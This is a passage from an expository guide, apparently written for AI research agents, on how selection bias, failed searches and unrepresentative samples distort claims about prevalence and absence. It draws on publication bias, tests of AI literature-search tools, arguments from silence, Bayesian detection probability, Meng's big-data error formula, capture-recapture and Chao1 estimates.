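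The missing trials account for only about half of that difference. If every published trial had kept the FDA's verdict, 37 of 51 (73%) would have been positive. Another 11 papers reported more favourable conclusions than the FDA had reached, which raised the figure to 94%. An agent looking for gaps would not notice these papers, because they were published. It would have to compare each one with the FDA's file. Most subjects have no such register, and a hospital that tries vests for a month and gives up, for example, has no duty to tell anyone.

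### What the search tools could not reach

Recall is the share of relevant items that a search finds, and measuring it requires a list of those items. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a list of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had compiled the list with other colleagues for an earlier review. In July and August 2026, they gave five AI tools the same prompt, asking for as many articles containing the phrase as possible. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of the listed articles, and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. The other three tools found far fewer, with 16 for Gemini Deep Research, 15 for Claude Code and seven for the web version of Claude. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true figure may be higher. Together the five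 tools found 57 of the 102.

The tools' browser and login settings differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models. To isolate the effect of access, a second test ran the same prompt twice in both Codex and Claude Code, once with no library access and once signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Newer models have since replaced these, but they face the same paywalls without a subscription.

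Other losses came at particular stages, and some would have been invisible to the agent:

- **Digitisation.** For articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005, the publisher's site offers the text only as a scanned image. The five tools found two of these 11 articles, compared with seven of 11 from the same period in other journals. No error message appears in such a case, because the phrase simply fails to match.
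- **Indexing.** A search for the phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full text.
- **Blocked software.** The American Meteorological Society's articles are free to read after a year, but its website refused Claude Code's automated requests. Before login, Claude Code found none of the 11 on the list, while Codex, which the site let in, found eight.
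- **Cut-offs.** Google Scholar interrupted Claude Code after 15 results. When that happens, the ranking decides which articles the agent ever hears of.

These losses also skewed the results toward recent articles. The tools found 21 of the 27 articles published since 2020 but only 36 of the 75 older ones. Recent articles are 26% of the full list and 37% of the articles found, so an agent that used its results to describe the term's history would exaggerate the term's recent popularity.

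People built the list by searching Google Scholar, Web of Science and publishers' sites, so an article that none of these covers is missing from both the list and the tools' results. An exact phrase is easy to search for, and recall may be lower for a subject with no fixed name, such as ways to stop people interrupting nurses. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a separate study, by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which three language models missed more than 60% of the relevant literature on a topic.

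The wording of a query can make a search miss every relevant article. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) had a language model write searches for 81 medical reviews whose included articles were already known. Average recall was 0.62, but 35 searches found every target article and 18 found none. Adding a first step to identify the elements of the question, such as the patients and the treatment, raised average recall to 0.87 and reduced the number of searches that found none to three. An agent that relied on one of the 18 failed searches could have reported that nobody had studied the question, even though target articles existed in all 81 cases.

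Full access does not guarantee a correct count either. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked them to record, among other things, whether each article treated the Spanish plume as a substantial topic or mentioned it in passing. The earlier review had classed 18 as substantial. All three tools recognised those 18, but Codex also classed 66 of the passing mentions as substantial, Google's NotebookLM 65 and Claude 34. An agent using these labels would report that 51% to 82% of the articles discuss the plume in depth, depending on the tool, while the review's figure is 18%. The syntheses that the tools then wrote had a related fault, with one claiming "absolute consensus" on a point although the prompt had forbidden this unless the sources demonstrated it.

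### How modest losses multiply

In the hospital example, a practice present in 20% of hospitals made up 2.4% of what the agent read. This can happen without any single stage being badly biased. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use one method to prevent interruptions. In 200 the method is a vest, and in 800 it is something else. Each hospital can produce one document about its method. The figures below are invented, but none of the losses is extreme.

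| Stage reached | Vest hospitals | Other hospitals | Vests as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Someone wrote about the method | 50 | 640 | 7.2% |
| The document is online and searchable | 40 | 560 | 6.7% |
| It ranks high for one of the agent's queries | 16 | 480 | 3.2% |
| The agent opens it and it stays in the context | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |

Overall, vest hospitals reach the context at a rate of 5% and other hospitals at 50%. As a calculation,

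(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.01 / 0.41 ≈ 2.4%.

The largest difference is in the first step, where other hospitals are about three times as likely to write about their method. The later steps widen the gap by factors of about 1.1, 2.1 and 1.3, for a combined factor of ten across all four steps.

An agent that reads 40 of these documents will on average see one about vests, and more than a third of the time it will see none. It could therefore write "rare" on one run and "no hospital uses vests" on another, even though the hospitals are the same. Reading all 410 would rule out the claim that no hospital uses vests, but it would make "rare" seem better supported. The usual formula for a random sample would give a 95% range of roughly 1% to 4%, which looks precise but excludes the true figure of 20%.

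Better searching would only partly correct the estimate. If the agent found, opened and remembered every searchable document, vests would make up 40 of 600, or 6.7%. Most of the loss happened in hospitals where nobody wrote anything, and the agent would need another way to reach them, such as a telephone survey. It can also correct its estimate if it has independent evidence of the rate at which each group of hospitals reaches its sample. Dividing each count by its rate gives 10/0.05 = 200 vest hospitals and 400/0.50 = 800 others. Without such evidence, it can at least calculate how much its answer would change under different plausible rates.

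### Questions to answer before counting

Not every task needs a full reconstruction. Tay, in *Better AI Search Rubrics*, notes that someone supporting a systematic review has to know what was searched, how, and whether the search can be repeated, while an undergraduate writing an essay on a familiar topic may not. But an agent that is about to write "most", "rare", "first" or "none" is making a claim that depends on the selection process, even in an essay. Before it counts anything, it should be able to answer these questions:

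1. What is one case? Five documents may describe the same hospital, and one survey may describe 50.
2. What is the full set of cases that the claim covers, and roughly how large is it?
3. Who wrote these documents, and why? A supplier of vests and a safety inspector have different reasons to mention them.
4. Which cases could not have produced a document within reach, because nobody recorded them, kept the record, published it or put it online?
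5. What do the indexes behind the search cover, in dates, languages and full text?
6. Which queries did the agent run, how many results did each one return, and how many of those did it see, open and read in full? Which pages failed to load?
7. If a document does not mention the practice, would it have done so had the practice been there? A staffing report that never mentions vests reveals nothing about vests.
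8. Do the labels hold up when the agent rereads a few of the documents it counted?
9. At which stages does the thing being counted change a document's chance of getting through, in which direction, and by roughly how much?

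## Deciding when a failed search supports a claim of absence

Historians have long asked whether a document would have mentioned a practice if the practice had existed. They use the term "argument from silence" for the inference that, because a source doesn't mention something, it probably did not happen or the author did not know of it.

In 1874 Walter Cassels, an English critic of orthodox Christianity, argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius, a later church historian who had read Papias, does not report that Papias mentioned either Gospel. J. B. Lightfoot replied that Cassels had stacked one silence on another, concluding that A knew nothing of B "because C does not say that A says anything of B". A lead agent makes the same inference when it decides that no hospital diverts its calls because a subagent's summary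 does not report that any document mentions the practice.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks the argument into three questions, which Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies to Cassels. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If the author noticed it, how likely is a written record? If there was a record, how likely is it to have survived and reached today's historians? Multiplying the three answers gives the rough chance that historians would have evidence of the event if it happened. If each answer is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and a historian who began with even odds and found no evidence should be 79% sure that the event did not happen. If each is 0.67, the historian should be less than 60% sure.

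Cassels's argument depends on six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. Even if each is 0.95, confidence in absence rises from 50% to only 79%. If each is 0.6, it rises to 51%, so the historian has learned almost nothing from the silence.

### A silence that carried weight and one that misled

In the early 1930s the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell in Palestine, the mound that most scholars took to be the biblical city of Ai. She found remains from before and after the Middle and Late Bronze Ages but essentially nothing from those periods. Many scholars concluded from this gap that the events at Ai in the Book of Joshua had not happened. A larger excavation thirty years later confirmed her result, and trial digs at other candidate sites found no settlement from the right period either.

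*Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) explains why archaeologists accept arguments from missing evidence when historians who work from texts usually don't. Settled people leave many objects behind, stone and pottery survive for thousands of years, and excavators search the soil square by square. Some defenders of the biblical account suggested that later events had removed every trace of the city, but most archaeologists found this contrived.

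Archaeologists long held that people arrived in the Americas no earlier than about 13,500 years ago, partly because many excavated sites had yielded nothing older. Finds at other sites have since strongly challenged that date. The conclusions drawn about each excavated site may have been sound. The mistake was extending them to two continents, which Wallach treats as a separate inference that needs its own support. An agent makes the same mistake when it fails to find something in one set of documents and concludes that it doesn't exist anywhere.

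### How far an empty search lowers the probability

Detection probability, *d*, is the chance that a given search would have found the thing if it existed. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that it exists, and assume that the search never produces a false find. An empty result can then come about in two ways. Either the thing exists and the search missed it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it does not exist, with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pd*, so after a failed search the probability that the thing exists is

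*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the thing exists in 50 out of 100 questions of this sort, a search with *d* = 0.6 finds it in 30 and misses it in 20. The search comes back empty for 70 questions, and in 20 of those, or 29%, the thing exists. With *d* = 0.95, the search misses only 2.5 of the 50 on average, and that share drops to about 5%.

| Probability before the search | After failing at *d* = 0.2 | After failing at *d* = 0.6 | After failing at *d* = 0.95 |
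|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 78% | 31% |

The bottom row probably fits diverted phone calls. There are thousands of hospitals and the idea is simple, so 90% seems a reasonable starting probability that at least one hospital does this. If the agent's search had a 20% chance of finding such a hospital, a failed search lowers that probability to 88%. If the agent then writes "no hospital diverts its calls", the claim is probably false given the agent's own evidence.

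In the top row, a poor search lowers the probability that the thing exists only from 10% to 8%. The final figure looks like a solid negative finding mainly because the probability was already low before the search. If the agent reports that the thing probably does not exist, it should give the reason it had beforehand and not credit the search.

It is also easy to mistake the chance that a search would miss something that exists for the chance that it exists. In *A simple Bayesian method of inferring extinction*, Alroy (2014) criticizes most earlier methods for calculating the chance of not seeing a species if it is still alive, when people want to know the chance that it is extinct if nobody has seen it. Finding nothing in a search that misses 5% of what exists does not by itself justify 95% confidence in absence. If the thing had a 90% chance of existing before the search, it still has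 a 31% chance afterward.

The value of *d* depends on how many cases there would be to find. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of finding any given hospital that diverts its calls. If 100 hospitals do this, and the agent's chances of finding each are independent, it will find at least one 99% of the time. If only one does, the agent will find it 5% of the time. An empty search can therefore be strong evidence against "many hospitals do this" but very weak evidence against "one does". To claim that no hospital does this, the agent has to use the value of *d* for a single case.

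Archaeologists have to allow for false finds, because a stray piece of pottery can end up in the wrong layer. Wallach adds a term for this, *q*, the chance that a stray trace is present at a site that nobody occupied in the period. An empty search is then (1 − *dq*)/(1 − *d*) times as likely if the site was unoccupied as if people had lived there. With *q* at 0.1, finding nothing in an excavation that detects 80% of traces (*d* = 0.8) gives a ratio of 4.6 and lowers a 50% chance of occupation to 18%. Finding nothing in one walk across the surface, which detects 20%, gives a ratio of 1.2 and lowers the chance only to 45%.

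Excavators at Et-Tell reported a few sherds that might have come from the missing periods, and archaeologists set them aside as out of place. An agent should be slower to dismiss a single odd document, because it can open the document and check. One real hospital is also enough to disprove a claim of "no hospital", whereas a few sherds are not enough to show that there was a city.

### What is wrong and right about the slogan

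A failed search is some evidence of absence whenever *d* is above zero and the thing's existence was uncertain, because the formula then gives a result lower than *p*. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised, is therefore false, taken literally, when someone has made a real search.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more general proof, quoted on the economics site Econlib. The probability that something exists, as judged before a search, is a weighted average of its probability after the search succeeds and its probability after the search fails, so if success would raise the probability, failure must lower it. Yudkowsky's post *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* opens with an example of the opposite reasoning. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage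 by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". Since sabotage would have counted as evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives three conditions for treating a failed search as evidence of absence. The searcher must be less than certain that the thing exists, must look for evidence that is more likely if it does, and must take everything else they know into account. Someone who looks outside a cabin and finds no bear tracks has evidence that no bear came by. They would have no evidence either way if a friend in the cabin liked to cover up bear tracks, or if they had never looked outside.

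Research agents often run searches that could not have found what they were looking for, and don't notice. A page that failed to load, or a query to an index that does not cover the subject, returns nothing whether or not the thing exists. Then *d* is zero, and the formula gives back *p* unchanged.

Stephens also concedes that the proof doesn't show how much the probability should fall, and the slogan is much easier to defend as a claim about the size of that fall. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who studied missing links in the fossil record, reads it charitably to mean that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. Fossils are so hard to find that *d* might be 0.1. With the same figure for *q*, failing to find an intermediate species is only 1.1 times as likely if the species never existed as it is if the species did exist.

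### When an argument from ignorance is sound

Logic textbooks have long listed a more general version of this reasoning, the argument from ignorance, as a fallacy. The arguer concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued that some of these arguments are good because they contain an unstated premise, "if this were true, I would have evidence of it", and the conclusion follows when that premise holds.

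One of Walton's examples is a railway timetable. If it does not list Hatfield among a train's stops, we can conclude that the train does not stop there. This inference relies on the timetable being complete, a condition Walton calls epistemic closure, which amounts to the closed-world assumption.

Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, treat closure as a matter of degree. Someone organising a staff picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence that Smith is coming if nobody has replied yet, but it shows that he is if everyone has replied. In between, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

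They also asked 72 students how convincing they found such arguments about a train timetable, a library catalogue, medical notes and a newspaper archive. The ratings varied widely by source. Students were more willing to conclude that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing (6.2 out of 10) than that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as there (4.0). These ratings don't measure how often the arguments are right, but the difference makes sense if libraries log loans more reliably than they log what is on the shelf. An agent using any record should likewise check which facts its keepers reliably enter.

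Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, hold that the form of an argument from ignorance does not make it good or bad. "No toxic effects were observed, so the drug is not toxic" and "nobody has disproved ghosts, so ghosts exist" both rest on missing evidence. The drug argument can be strong because a proper trial would probably reveal toxicity, while the ghost argument is weak because no available test would be likely to settle the matter and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. Their earlier paper, *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, calls the textbook cases "not unsound but simply weak". Their formula for a negative test result reduces to the one above when the test never gives a false positive.

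Walton's yes-or-no test suits timetables and official registers. For a web search, the agent needs Hahn and Oaksford's version, because "I would have evidence of it" is rarely clearly true or false there.

Wallach reports that McGrew accepts the same mathematics and grants that an argument from silence can be arbitrarily strong, because the ratio grows without bound as *d* approaches 1. But he argues that *d* is usually small in history, because many things can keep an event out of the surviving texts, and he concludes that the argument there "will have very little force".

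A research agent works mostly from texts, so it should share McGrew's pessimism by default. The exceptions are cases like Et-Tell, where the thing would have left many durable traces in a place that someone has searched thoroughly. A national law requiring vests would appear in the official gazette, hospital policies and nursing magazines, so an agent that checked all three and found nothing would have a good argument that no such law exists. Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence against a habit on one ward, which might leave no trace except a note on the staffroom wall.

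### If the detection probability is a guess

All of this depends on *d*, and agents seldom have a measured value for it. In 1966 the philosopher John Lange raised the problem that a historical event may be unique, which may make it impossible to say how likely a given author was to hear of it. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, draws on a similar worry to interpret the slogan as meaning that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. For a missing fossil, the calculation depends on where the species lived and how well its bones would have been preserved, and competent scientists can disagree about both.

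This is a serious objection to any single figure. An agent that writes "there is a 29% chance that such a hospital exists" has made up most of the precision. Milstead replies that we can still use a range, from the lowest plausible probabilities to the highest. If *p* is 50% and *d* is between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability after a failed search is between 23% and 41%, which is too high to support "there is none". If *p* could also be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the range widens to between 11% and 62%, and the search doesn't support even "probably none".

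The range mostly helps by ruling things out, which is what an overconfident agent needs. It can also work backwards from the claim it wants to make. To bring the probability down to a target *t*, a search needs a detection probability of at least

(*p* − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *t*)).

If the agent starts out 50% confident that the thing exists, a failed search lowers that to 20% when *d* is 0.75, to about 5% when *d* is 0.95, and to about 1% when *d* is 0.99. The agent only has to judge whether its search would have found an existing example at least 95 times in 100, so it doesn't need an exact value for *d*. A handful of web queries plainly falls short of that standard.

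Sometimes a test gives a better estimate of *d* than a guess. In the test that used 102 articles on the Spanish plume, Codex found 42 without library access and 82 with it. If a further article were about as easy to find as those, *d* would be 0.41 or 0.80, and a failed search would lower a 50% probability that the article exists to 37% or 16%. An article that nobody has listed is probably harder to find than the listed ones, so the true probabilities are likely higher than these.

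Not everyone thinks a high *d* is necessary. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer points out that scientists who study the deep past use absent evidence even when they had little hope of finding any, and considers this legitimate because it helps them investigate related hypotheses. That is a good reason for an agent to treat a failed search with a low *d* as a lead and look elsewhere, but not to tell a user that the thing doesn't exist.

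### Five failed searches may count as one

An agent usually runs more than one query. Suppose it runs five, each with a 60% chance of finding the thing if it exists, and all five fail. If the failures were independent, the chance of missing the thing every time would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the whole search would have a detection probability of about 99%. A 50% prior probability that the thing exists would then fall to about 1%.

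But similar queries tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose that, when the thing exists, there is a 30% chance that the search engine's index has no document about it, and that otherwise each query has a six-in-seven chance of finding it. One query still succeeds 60% of the time, since 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. But the chance that at least one of five queries succeeds is just under 70%, because rewording a query can't find a document that isn't indexed. After five failures, the probability that the thing exists is 23%, compared with 29% after one. If all five queries miss the same things, it stays at 29%.

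*The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, a blog post about the silence of early Christian sources on the empty tomb, correctly combines silences using the chain rule of probability. It multiplies the chance that the first source would be silent if the event had happened by the chance that the second would be silent given that the first was, and so on. In the example above, the first query has a 40% chance of missing something that exists. If it does miss it, the second has a 79% chance of missing it too, and if both miss it, the third has a 96% chance. A third failure is then nearly certain whether or not the thing exists, so it gives the agent almost no evidence of absence.

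Using more agents doesn't solve this if they all have the same model and search tool. Five subagents reporting "nothing found" may amount to one failed search. A useful next search is one that could find what the earlier ones were bound to miss, such as a search in a different index, another language or an archive's own catalogue, or an email to a specialist. When two queries return mostly the same documents, the agent should count them as one search.

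### Choosing the words

Before wording the claim, the agent should decide which hospitals and which country it covers, and up to what date. It should then use the least favourable plausible values, which are the highest *p* and the lowest *d*. It should calculate *d* for a single case and count similar queries once. In the table, the user has asked about a group of 12 hospitals whose managers would know how their wards handle calls.

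| Wording | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "There is none" | A complete record covers the whole claim, or the chance that one exists is below 1% on the least favourable values | "None of the group's 12 hospitals diverts its calls. All 12 managers answered, and each said no." |
| "Probably none" | The chance that one exists is below 20% on the least favourable values, and the agent can say why | "Probably none of the 12 does. Ten managers answered, and each said no." |
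| "I did not find one in these sources" | Everything else | "I found no hospital that diverts its calls in the parts I read of 40 documents, most of them from two queries." |

In the middle row, if exactly one hospital in the group diverted its calls and all 12 managers were equally likely to reply, the chance of hearing about it would be 10 in 12, or 0.83. Starting from even odds that one hospital diverts its calls, that leaves a 14% chance that it is one of the two whose managers didn't reply. The wording would still be right if the starting probability were 55%, but not if it were 60% or more. It would also be wrong if managers whose hospitals divert calls were less likely to reply.

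The 1% and 20% cut-offs are conventions. An agent checking for known side effects of a drug should use stricter ones than an agent looking for a precedent to mention in a speech. Outside complete records, very few searches will justify "there is none", and most web searches won't justify "probably none" either. The third wording lets the agent add what it believes on other grounds. In the original hospital example, the agent could have added that with thousands of hospitals in the world, at least one probably does divert its calls.

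## Estimating how much was not seen

Even when an agent can't claim absence, it can sometimes estimate how much it missed. Statisticians have several formulas for this, and most need only a few counts. But the formulas return a number even when their assumptions are false, and search results violate most of them.

### None in 40

Suppose someone draws 40 hospitals by lottery, phones each one and learns that none diverts its calls during the medicine round. If 5% of all hospitals did this, there would still be a 13% chance of drawing 40 that don't. If 10% did, the chance would be only 1.5%. By convention, the upper limit is the share *p* at which the chance is 5%. Each draw misses with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the limit is the solution of

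(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 40 hospitals, the rule gives an upper limit of 7.5%, and the exact solution is 7.2%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 40 operations without a death can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 7.5%, not that the operation is safe.

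That figure is an upper limit, so it makes a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a cautious upper limit in further calculations can backfire, and recommends starting from what the analyst already knows. With only 40 blank results, the estimate depends heavily on that starting point. Two standard ways of representing complete ignorance, a uniform prior and a Jeffreys prior, give average estimates of 2.4% and 1.2% for the same 40 hospitals.

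*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose none of the 40 hospitals diverts its calls and none locks the door of the medicine room. Adding the two limits gives an upper limit of 14.4% for the share of hospitals that do one or the other. Applying the rule directly to "one or the other" gives 7.2%, because none of the 40 does either.

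The equation requires that every draw have the same chance *p* of picking a hospital that diverts its calls, and that the caller find out whenever this happens. An agent that has read 40 documents without seeing any mention of diverted calls cannot count this as the same result, 0 in 40, because most of the documents would not mention phone calls either way. If only three of them describe what happens to calls during the round, *n* is three and the exact limit is 63%.

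Selection can distort the estimate as much. Suppose all 40 documents did describe phone calls, but hospitals that divert calls were only a tenth as likely as others to reach the agent. Then 7.2% is the upper limit on diverting hospitals' share of the documents within reach. The formula for *r* from the vest example converts this to an upper limit of 44% on their share of hospitals.

Even with a perfect lottery, the rule can't show that no hospitals diverted their calls. In a country with 1,000 hospitals, an upper limit of 7.2% allows for as many as 72 that did. If only one hospital diverted its calls, the lottery would have to draw 950 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of including it.

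### What a large biased sample is worth

The rule of three allows for bad luck in the draw but not for bias. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that covers both. For any sample of *n* cases from a population of *N*, random or not, the sample average minus the true average is

*ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*.

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Data quality, *ρ*, is the correlation across the whole population between having the trait and being in the sample. It is negative if the sample under-represents hospitals with vests and zero if it contains them in the right proportion. The quantity factor falls to zero when the sample includes every hospital. Difficulty, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the trait, which for a yes-or-no trait with true share *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). If all hospitals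 were alike, *σ* would be zero and a sample of one would be enough.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the sample was collected, provided the recorded values are correct. The error equals the covariance between the trait and sample membership, divided by the sampled fraction *n*/*N*. Writing that covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives the three factors.

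Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would typically be just as far off. It is approximately

*n* / ((*N* − *n*)*ρ*²).

In polling data from the 2016 US presidential election, *ρ* was about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. In the hospital example, when the share with vests was 20% among hospitals but 2.4% among documents, *ρ* was −0.37, and all 410 documents gave an estimate about as accurate as one from five randomly chosen hospitals.

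Random selection works because it keeps *ρ* to around 1/√*N*. This shrinks as the population grows and cancels the *N* in the quantity factor, which is why a random sample of 1,000 serves a country as well as a city. There is no reason to expect a correlation that comes from people's habits to shrink in the same way. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied the formula to a survey of 60,000 American adults from the 2024 election. The state samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas, but for estimating Trump's share of the vote, each was only as accurate as a random sample of between 12 and 22 people. Vermont's sample was equivalent to 12 random respondents and Texas's to 19.

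Vaccination surveys provide the best-known case, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting actual doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys with the CDC's count:

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
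| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's weekly sample had an effective size of less than ten. A random sample of ten people will typically miss a share near 50% by about 16 points, and the survey was off by about as much. Its conventional margin of error, however, was roughly a quarter of a point. Bradley and colleagues repeat Meng's warning that more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

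Part of the bias came from who answered. Adults without a college degree were under-represented in the Facebook survey by nearly 20 points, and its operators did not weight the answers by education. Weighting would not have been enough, because the Census Bureau weighted its survey by education and race, and in late May its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Axios–Ipsos put more effort into recruitment, drawing its panel from postal addresses and giving tablets to members without internet access. Its small size does not explain its accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at also missed the CDC's figure.

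The Facebook survey's operators accept that it overestimated vaccination but dispute that it was only as informative as a random sample of a handful of people. In *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply to an earlier version of the study, they argue that they designed the survey to track trends and compare places, while Meng's formula measures only the error in an average. Matching the survey's accuracy in ranking the 50 states by vaccination rate would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and more than 70,000 in some earlier weeks.

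This objection is good and applies to agents too. If the same biases affect documents from France and Spain, an agent may be able to tell which country uses vests more, even if it can't estimate either share. Comparisons over time are riskier. Bradley and colleagues found that the two big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, much as the search tools' results would exaggerate the growth of interest in the Spanish plume.

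Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the formula does not account for wrong answers. If people misreport their vaccinations, calculating *ρ* from the total error attributes all of that error to selection. For an agent, the equivalent is a wrong label, such as counting a passing mention as a substantial discussion, which finding more representative documents would not fix.

An agent can't calculate *ρ* from its own sample, because everything it has read is in the sample and it has nothing to compare it with. Bradley and colleagues needed the CDC's count to calculate *ρ*, and Meng needed the election result. An agent can sometimes use a value calculated for a similar case. Chooi used the average *ρ* from the 2016 election to correct the 2024 estimates, which cut the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. That worked because the bias was similar in both elections.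 If someone had surveyed every hospital in one country about vests, an agent could compare its documents with that survey and apply the same correction to a neighbouring country, as long as it explained why hospitals in both were likely to publish in similar ways.

### How much two searches overlap

When the user wants a number of hospitals rather than a share, an agent can use capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, lets them go and later catches a second batch. If 40% of the marked fish turn up in the second batch, that batch presumably contains about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

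Suppose one search finds 30 hospitals that use vests, another finds 20, and 12 appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all hospitals with vests, there must be 20/0.4 = 50 of them. In general, the estimate is

(number found by the first search × number found by the second) / number found by both,

which here is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The agent has seen 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 of them, so 12 are missing. Even under ideal conditions this is a rough figure, with an approximate 95% range from 38, the number already seen, to about 61.

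The method works only if hospitals that are easier for one search to find are not also easier for the other to find. Web searches nearly always break this condition, because a hospital that has published a trial of its vests and issued a press release will come up whichever way the agent searches. The table shows average results for a case where 100 hospitals have vests and 20 of those hospitals are famous for their vests. The two searches are independent within each group.

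| | Hospitals | First search finds | Second search finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 20 | 18 (90%) | 12 (60%) | 10.8 |
| Obscure | 80 | 12 (15%) | 8 (10%) | 1.2 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The agent sees the same counts as before, 30, 20 and 12, and again estimates 50, half the true number. Nine-tenths of the overlap comes from the famous hospitals. The formula assumes that a large overlap means the searches were thorough, but here the overlap is large mostly because the searches were all more likely to find the same hospitals.

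The mistake can also affect claims of absence. The agent would believe that it had found 38 of 50 hospitals, or 76%, and might use that figure as its detection probability. Suppose it then asks whether the hospital on a particular island uses vests. It starts from even odds, and neither search has turned up anything. With a detection probability of 76%, the chance that the hospital uses vests falls to 19%, just low enough for "probably none". But if the hospital is one of the obscure ones, the two searches had only a 23.5% chance of finding it even if it uses vests, so the chance that it does is still 43%.

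The Spanish plume test shows the same bias in real searches. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. With an overlap of 25, capture-recapture estimates a total of 67, compared with the 102 articles on the list, and a larger overlap would make the estimate lower.

Some errors push the estimate up instead. A search in English and another in Portuguese may hardly overlap because they cover different hospitals, which greatly inflates the estimated total. Missed matches also inflate it. If three of the 12 shared hospitals appear under different names in the two searches and the agent doesn't notice, the overlap drops to nine and the estimate rises to 67. With an overlap of one or two, a single matching error can double or halve the estimate, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero.

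### Lost books and things seen only once

An agent with a single collection of documents can judge how much it missed by counting the methods it saw in only one document. If new documents keep mentioning methods it has already seen several times, it has probably found most of them. If half the methods appear in just one document each, it has probably missed others.

The Good–Turing formula, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, turns this into a probability. If *a* kinds of thing appear exactly once among *n* sightings, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new kind is about *a*/*n*. A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds are missing. If *b* kinds appear exactly twice, the number never seen is at least about

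*a*² / (2*b*).

To see why, suppose that every kind turns up *λ* times on average and that the actual counts vary only by chance. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then in the proportions 1 : *λ* : *λ*²/2. Squaring the figure for kinds seen once and dividing by twice the figure for kinds seen twice gives *λ*²/*λ*² = 1, which is the figure for kinds never seen. If some kinds are harder to find than others, more go unseen than the formula predicts, so the result is a minimum.

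*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) uses Chao1 to estimate how much medieval fiction about knights and heroes has disappeared. It treats each work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. Across six languages, it counts 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts, with 326 works surviving in one manuscript and 143 in two. The formula gives 326²/(2 × 143) ≈ 372 lost works, for an original total of about 1,170. By this estimate, 68.3% of the works survive, with a 95% range of 63.2% to 73.5%.

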